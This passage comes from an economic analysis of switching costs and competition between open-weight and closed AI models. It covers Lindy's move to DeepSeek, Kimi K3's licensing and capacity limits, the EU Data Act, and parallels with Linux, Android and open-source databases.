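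Lindy first replayed real tasks through several models. It found that the same model could score differently on different hosts, possibly because some hosts had compressed the weights to save memory. It then used an automated method to adjust its prompts until DeepSeek's scores roughly matched those of the old setup. Finally, it moved a small share of users, including its own staff, to DeepSeek and monitored for several weeks whether they used the assistant less.

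Kimi K2.5, an earlier candidate, had done well in the replayed tasks but failed with real users. One said it felt as if the assistant had undergone "brain surgery overnight". Lindy would have made the wrong choice if it had relied on test scores alone.

The savings easily justified this careful migration. If Lindy's bill had been $4 million a year, a 90% cut would have repaid a $250,000 migration in about 25 days. Crivello said he would return to Claude if Anthropic cut its prices, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek, saving millions*. Lindy kept its tests and its connection to Claude, so it could go back for much less than it cost to leave.

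### The dependence that remains with open weights

Once the insurer has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't switch it off. An order like the one in June could still forbid American hosts to serve the model, and using it might become illegal. The downloaded copy also won't improve by itself, so the insurer needs its own training staff or a new release from the developer to get a better model.

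Developers can stop releasing weights. Meta published its Llama models openly through 2025, but in April 2026, as Xu and colleagues note, it launched Muse Spark without downloadable weights. It returned to open releases with Muse Glimmer in August. Companies that had built on Llama 4, released in April 2025, therefore had to wait 16 months for Meta's next open model or adapt their products to another developer's model. At the pace Mozilla estimates, the tasks the best closed models can handle would have become about 7.5 times longer in that time. The same could happen on a larger scale with Alibaba's Qwen, which has more than 150,000 published derivatives.

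Licences can limit what a customer builds. Llama 4's terms bar companies based in the European Union from using the model, so a French insurer could not have built its own tool on it. Kimi K2.5's licence requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue or 100 million monthly users to display the model's name. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 but did not mention Kimi at release, and acknowledged it only after a user found the name in the software. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, said Cursor had access through an authorised commercial arrangement with Fireworks, which hosts the model. If US law barred federal contractors from using Chinese models, Cursor would need a new base model and would have to repeat much of its training.

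Large models also tie customers to hosts and hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Taboga. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill more than seven chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and processing claims would take more memory still. Few insurers would buy that much hardware for one tool, so most would depend on a host. Verint's choice, Qwen3-32B, has about a ninetieth as many weights and can run on a single chip.

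Staff may cost more than the chips. One engineer at $150,000 a year would cost the larger insurer about eight times its $18,600 bill for a closed model's tokens. If that engineer left, the insurer might struggle to maintain the system, so it would depend on one employee instead of a supplier. Running its own model makes sense for this insurer only if it highly values control of its data, or if the engineer can support many other tools.

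### Whether coding agents make moving cheaper

AI agents can now do much of the programming in a migration. In Kim's data, 43% of the code changes listed an AI coding assistant as co-author. Venkataraman and colleagues' automated system reduced the human work of adapting a prompt from 60 days to 2. If such tools halved the insurer's $70,000 bill for connections and cut the $20,000 for prompts by 90%, the migration would cost $197,000. A tool that is two points more accurate and $40,000 a year cheaper would then need to keep its lead for about 15 months, instead of 26, to be worth buying.

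The other items are harder to reduce. At Verint, three people had to judge 146 answers together, agreeing on rules for borderline cases as they went, before the company could trust its automatic scoring. Verint also tried software that rewrites prompts for a new model, but none of the rewritten prompts was clearly better than the original. In an afternoon, an agent can write a test that compares two models' recommendations, but someone who understands insurance must still decide which recommendation was right.

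Developers in Kim's study also seem rarely to have tested their changes. Only about 4.5% of the changes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Software that makes it easier to switch models but not to test them could lead to more switching and more unnoticed errors.

### What the EU Data Act covers

European law addresses some of the other costs of switching. Since 12 September 2025, the EU Data Act's switching rules have applied to "data processing services", which cover cloud computing and software used over the internet. This would normally include a hosted claims tool, and probably access to a hosted model. The rules protect customers in the EU wherever the provider is based.

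A provider can require no more than two months' notice before a customer starts to switch. It then normally has 30 days to complete the transfer, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027 it may not charge for switching, including for transferring the data out. It can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, so an insurer that has committed to three years of spending may still have to pay to leave.

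The customer has a right to the data it entered and the data generated by its use of the tool, but not to the provider's trade secrets. The insurer could therefore take its claims, its prompts and the tool's past recommendations. It could not demand the weights of a closed model, and its right to a version fine-tuned on its own claims is unclear, because that version combines the insurer's records with the supplier's weights.

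Only providers of basic computing infrastructure have to help customers reach equivalent performance with a new supplier. For a claims tool or a hosted model, the provider must offer open interfaces and export the data in a common format. A European insurer would still have to pay to adapt its prompts, test the new model on past claims and retrain its adjusters.

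## Who profits when one layer becomes free

An insurer that can switch models cheaply, or download one for free, pays less for the model in its claims tool. Whether it keeps the saving depends on how much competition there is to supply the other parts. Suppose a working tool is worth $200,000 a year to the insurer and needs a model and a live connection to its claims system. If only one company can provide the connection, it can charge up to $120,000 when the model costs $80,000. If an open-weight model cuts that cost to $20,000, the company can raise its price to $180,000, leaving the insurer no better off. If several companies could provide the connection, competition would hold its price down and the insurer would keep most of the $60,000 saving.

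A cheaper model also makes the tool affordable for smaller insurers, which then need connections too. Companies therefore have a reason to make the products used with their own as cheap as possible. The programmer Joel Spolsky wrote on his blog, Joel on Software (2002), that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements", meaning that they want interchangeable suppliers to compete to sell whatever else their customers must buy. Gwern's *Laws of Tech* quotes his example of Microsoft. As personal computers became cheap and interchangeable, more people bought them, and each new computer needed an operating system, which Microsoft sold.

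### Linux on servers and desktops

In 1991, Linus Torvalds released Linux, an operating system that anyone can copy and change. It now runs on all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and on most cloud servers, but in 2024 it ran on only about 4% of desktop computers, by StatCounter's measure of web traffic.

Taboga attributes the split to users' different needs. Companies with many servers and their own engineers wanted to inspect and repair the code, choose their hardware and avoid a licence fee for every machine. Most other buyers wanted a finished product with support and training. On desktops, Windows also came with new computers and ran the programs people already used, so a free operating system saved them little.

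Revenue followed a different pattern from use. The figures below are for the financial years closest to 2018, the last year before IBM bought Red Hat, the largest company built on Linux.

| Company | What it sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat | Tested versions of Linux and other open software, with support | $3.4 billion |
| Microsoft | Windows for personal computers | About $20 billion |
| Amazon | Rented computing, much of it running Linux | $25.7 billion |

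Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $7.3 billion that year, more than twice Red Hat's entire revenue. Nobody can say how much of this Amazon owed to Linux, but a licence fee on every server would have raised its costs or its prices. IBM pledged to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001 and said a year later that it had earned nearly all of it back, mostly by selling hardware, software and services to Linux users. Microsoft at first fought Linux but later rented it out through its Azure cloud, where customers used it more than Windows by 2019, according to one of the company's engineers.

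Supporting a free product could still be a good business, as IBM's $34 billion purchase of Red Hat showed. But free software hurt companies that sold what it replaced. Sun Microsystems sold expensive servers with its own operating system, and cheap machines running Linux took much of that business. Sun was worth around $200 billion at its peak in 2000. Oracle bought it for $7.4 billion in 2010, though the end of the dot-com boom had already destroyed much of its value.

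### Android's open code and Google's control

Google publishes the basic code of Android, its phone operating system, and phone makers can use it for free. Android runs on about seven in ten of the world's smartphones. The free code doesn't include the Google Play app store, Google Maps or the background services that many apps need, and Google licenses these separately.

The European Commission ruled in 2018 that Google had used those licences illegally. Phone makers that wanted the Play store had to install Google's search app and browser too. They also had to promise not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google had not approved. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, which a court later reduced to €4.125 billion.

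Two cases suggest that Google controlled Android through its apps and store, since the code was the same for everyone. In 2014 Amazon released the Fire Phone, which used Android code without Google's apps. Within months it wrote off $170 million, mostly on unsold phones and commitments to suppliers, and soon dropped the phone. Missing apps were not the phone's only problem, since it was expensive and at first available from only one US network. In China, where Google's store is unavailable, phone makers run their own stores and sell hundreds of millions of Android phones. They don't lose customers at home for lack of Google Play, because their rivals lack it too.

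A lawyer for Oracle, which was suing Google, told a US court in 2016 that Android had brought Google $31 billion in revenue and $22 billion in profit since 2008. The makers of Android phones did less well. Counterpoint, a market research firm, estimated that in 2022 Apple sold 18% of smartphones and took 85% of the industry's operating profit. The makers of the other 82% shared the remaining 15%, so Apple earned about 26 times as much per phone as they did.

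Apple's share of profit supports Lambert's comparison of the best closed models to iPhones, because buyers kept paying more for a closed, integrated product while most people used a free operating system. But Apple controls the phone, the software and the store, so we can't tell from its profit how much buyers paid for quality and how much for the way the parts fit together.

### Open databases in the cloud

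An insurer can store its claims in an open-source database such as MySQL or PostgreSQL without buying a licence. Somebody still has to install, back up and repair it, and many companies pay a cloud provider to do this. Taboga notes that Amazon built a business around database software it didn't own. *Commoditizing Your Complements in the Cloud Era* (Rickard, 2021) describes this as a reversal of the PC era, when Microsoft wanted cheap hardware so that it could sell software. Cloud companies rent out hardware and benefit when the software is free.

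Some database developers decided that they were doing the work while Amazon collected the money. In October 2018 MongoDB changed its licence so that anyone who sold its database as a service would have to publish the code of all the software used to run that service. The Open Source Initiative does not recognise this licence as open source. Three months after the change, Amazon introduced DocumentDB, its own database that accepts many of MongoDB's commands.

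Elastic, which makes the search software Elasticsearch, dropped its open-source licence in January 2021. Amazon, which had sold a hosted version since 2015, continued to develop the last open release under the name OpenSearch. Elastic added an open-source licence again in 2024, but by then customers had two versions to choose from.

MongoDB and Elastic both kept growing despite Amazon's alternatives. MongoDB's annual revenue rose from $267 million in the year to January 2019 to $2 billion six years later, when about 70% of it came from its own cloud service. Elastic's rose from $608 million to $1.48 billion in the four years after it changed its licence. The new licences may have helped, but demand for cloud databases was growing anyway. MongoDB still lost $129 million in the year its revenue reached $2 billion. Its costs included renting computers for its cloud service from Amazon, Microsoft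 and Google.

### Kimi K3's licence and its shortage of computers

Moonshot faced the same problem as the database developers when it released Kimi K3, and it wrote a solution into the licence from the start. It sold the model only through its own service from 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3开放日*, users can run the model freely for internal research or inside their own products. But companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement if their revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months, under a clause quoted in Willison (2026), *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds that threshold, according to the blog Interconnected.

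The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon* reports that in August Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earned from K3. Amazon began offering the model in September under a revenue-sharing deal, and Alibaba's cloud agreed to a similar one, according to Yicai's *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026). The agreed shares are not public. At a 30% share, a host that spends $1 on computing has to charge at least 1/(1 − 0.3), or $1.43, to cover its costs.

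Giving Moonshot a share of revenue limits how far hosts can cut K3's price, which weakens the competition that usually keeps open models cheap. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven providers selling K3 on OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price, though they might have cut prices later.

Moonshot AI acknowledged in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. According to Taboga's figures, K3's cost falls between that of those two models and that of cheaper open models.

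| Model in July 2026 | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens per second | Cost of running one set of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | 73 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | 69 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | 33 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | 177 | $712 |

The last column accounts for the many tokens K3 uses. An insurer that needed only the quality of GLM-5.2 would have paid 3.4 times as much for K3 and waited longer for each answer. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper still, at $0.87 per million output tokens, according to Fortune (2026).

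Customers wanted K3 anyway. Three days after the launch, Moonshot paused new subscriptions but let existing subscribers keep their access. It wrote that "demand has pushed close to the limits of our current capacity". ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026) quotes an analyst who said Moonshot lacked the chips for the surge, mainly because it hadn't foreseen how popular K3 would be.

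Moonshot had run short of computing capacity before. After it released Kimi K2.5 early in the year, some business customers offered spending commitments and prepaid guarantees worth tens of millions of dollars for priority access to its computers, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). The K2.5 weights were free to download, so these customers were offering to pay for capacity.

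Open weights can also relieve a shortage of this kind. After Moonshot published K3, other companies with spare chips could serve the customers Moonshot had turned away, and the licence let Moonshot share in the revenue. EMI had no such arrangement with the larger rivals that took over its scanner market.

### How investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Taboga expects a strong open model to do the most harm to companies that sell little besides a model. He looked for this pattern in share prices around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3.

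| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

The US market as a whole fell by the same amount in both periods, but different companies lost the most. Taboga attributes this to what investors learned from each release. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported spending about $5.6 million on computing to train the underlying model, excluding earlier research, compared with an outside estimate of $79 million for GPT-4. Some analysts doubted the figure, but if good models needed so little computing, Nvidia might sell fewer chips.

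Moonshot made no similar claim about K3. In Taboga's reading, investors learned of one more supplier of near-frontier models at near-frontier prices. Zhipu and MiniMax competed directly with Moonshot and had few other businesses to fall back on. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish strong open models, but they have retail, phone, cloud or gaming businesses, and their shares barely fell or rose.

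Other explanations fit the July losses at least as well. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open model before K3, so Zhipu's investors may have reacted to the loss of that lead, as the quality position predicts. A conglomerate's share price is also a poor measure of how its AI business is doing. If that business made up 5% of Alibaba's value and lost 35%, Alibaba's shares would fall by only 1.75%. Alibaba and Tencent had also invested in Moonshot, so K3's success made their stakes more valuable.

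The table also cannot show that the releases caused the falls. Both periods came during earnings season, when companies report their results. In July, investors were also revaluing chip companies in general, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Taboga chose the dates by following market commentary and did not adjust the returns for any of these events. Some of the other news may have pushed prices up, so the effect of a release could be larger or smaller than the fall in the table.

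Comparing Nvidia with other chip companies removes some of this noise. In January 2025, Nvidia fell almost twice as far as the chip index. In July 2026 it fell less than the index, so the general drop in chip shares could account for its whole loss. Zhipu lost a third of its value in two days, which neither a war nor a revaluation of chipmakers obviously explains, so K3 probably contributed. But two releases are too few to establish a rule.

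Despite the fears of January 2025, Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Cheaper models led people to use many more tokens, and reasoning models and agents use more tokens per task. Weekly use of closed models from the leading US laboratories on OpenRouter grew nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, though their share of total use fell sharply.

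Zhipu's customers don't seem to have left either. LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* reports that Zhipu's annualised revenue reached $1.6 billion in August, compared with actual revenue of about $142 million in the first half of the year. Zhipu has not explained exactly what the annualised figure includes. Investors might still have been right that K3 would reduce Zhipu's future profits.

### Publishing weights to sell something else

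A developer that publishes weights earns most from them if it also sells what people need to use them. Nvidia's Nemotron models are the simplest example, because Nvidia sells chips and every customer who runs a model needs them. Nvidia also publishes the training data and methods for some Nemotron models, which helps other companies train models, and they buy more chips to do it.

Google's Gemma models come from the same research as its closed Gemini models, but are small enough to run on hardware from phones to cloud servers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models can run on a home computer's graphics card. Taboga compares these releases to Oracle's purchase of MySQL, a free rival to its main product. By supplying the free option themselves, companies keep a relationship with customers who may later want a stronger product. Google and OpenAI still keep their best models closed, so customers have a reason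 to pay. Taboga gives no figures on how many people move from free models to paid ones, and the companies may have had other motives, such as attracting researchers or responding to the Chinese releases.

DeepSeek has much less to sell around its models. It took in about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to a report by The Information that LatePost cites. Anthropic averaged that much revenue every nine hours in the third quarter. DeepSeek's revenue was still about ten times its total for 2025, and use of its models has grown since. But other hosts can sell its models too, and DeepSeek's revenue doesn't include what customers pay them.

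Alibaba has a large cloud business, but it has also been seeking a share of revenue from major users of its newest open model, according to The Jerusalem Post. If such deals become common, an insurer will still be able to inspect and run a model labeled "open", but it won't be able to assume that its host gets the model for free.

### Where weights differ from open-source code

Companies train open-weight models at great expense and publish them for strategic reasons. Taboga warns that these models are not a volunteer project like early Linux. Companies now pay most of Linux's developers too, but hundreds of firms can share the cost because each can add a driver or fix a fault in the same code. To train a large model, one organisation must find all the money at once, and two laboratories can't simply merge their weights to get a better one. Other contributors would carry on if IBM stopped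 paying for Linux, but if Moonshot stopped releasing models, replacing K3 would take a new training run.

For now, investors provide much of that money. They valued Moonshot at $35 billion after K3's release, more than a hundred times its annualised revenue in June. In Interconnects, Lambert suggests that open-model developers may eventually lack the revenue to keep up with rising research costs, and may build cheap models for specific jobs instead of trying to match Claude and GPT.

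Running costs are another difference. A company that already owns a server can install Linux on it for almost nothing, but every answer from a model uses chips and electricity. Suppose the larger insurer sends K3 a million claims a year, each with 9,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At Moonshot's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, it pays $42,000 for a model whose weights it could download for free. Few customers can run a model this large themselves, so companies that own many chips are in a stronger position than they were with Linux, which ran well on cheap machines.

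Models also age much faster than operating systems. Red Hat supports each major version of its Linux for ten years, which gives other companies time to build a business around it. Amazon had offered K3 for only about a month when Moonshot released its successor, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. The new model cost a third less per token and ran more than twice as fast, measured at 77 tokens per second in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes that it was behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on the same firm's index. The weights followed in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), from the software directory TrustList, reports that Moonshot also plans to retire its K2 models, the last of which dates from April, from its own service by the end of December.

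Fast progress reduces the value of any one model, which favours sellers whose customers, chips and contracts outlast it. But it also gives the developers of the best closed models a protection that Sun, for example, never had. Linux could catch up with Sun's operating system because what most customers needed from a server changed slowly. When an open model matches the best closed model of four months ago, closed developers can still sell to buyers who need today's best. If progress slowed, or if open models took the lead, free models would replace much more of what closed developers charge for.
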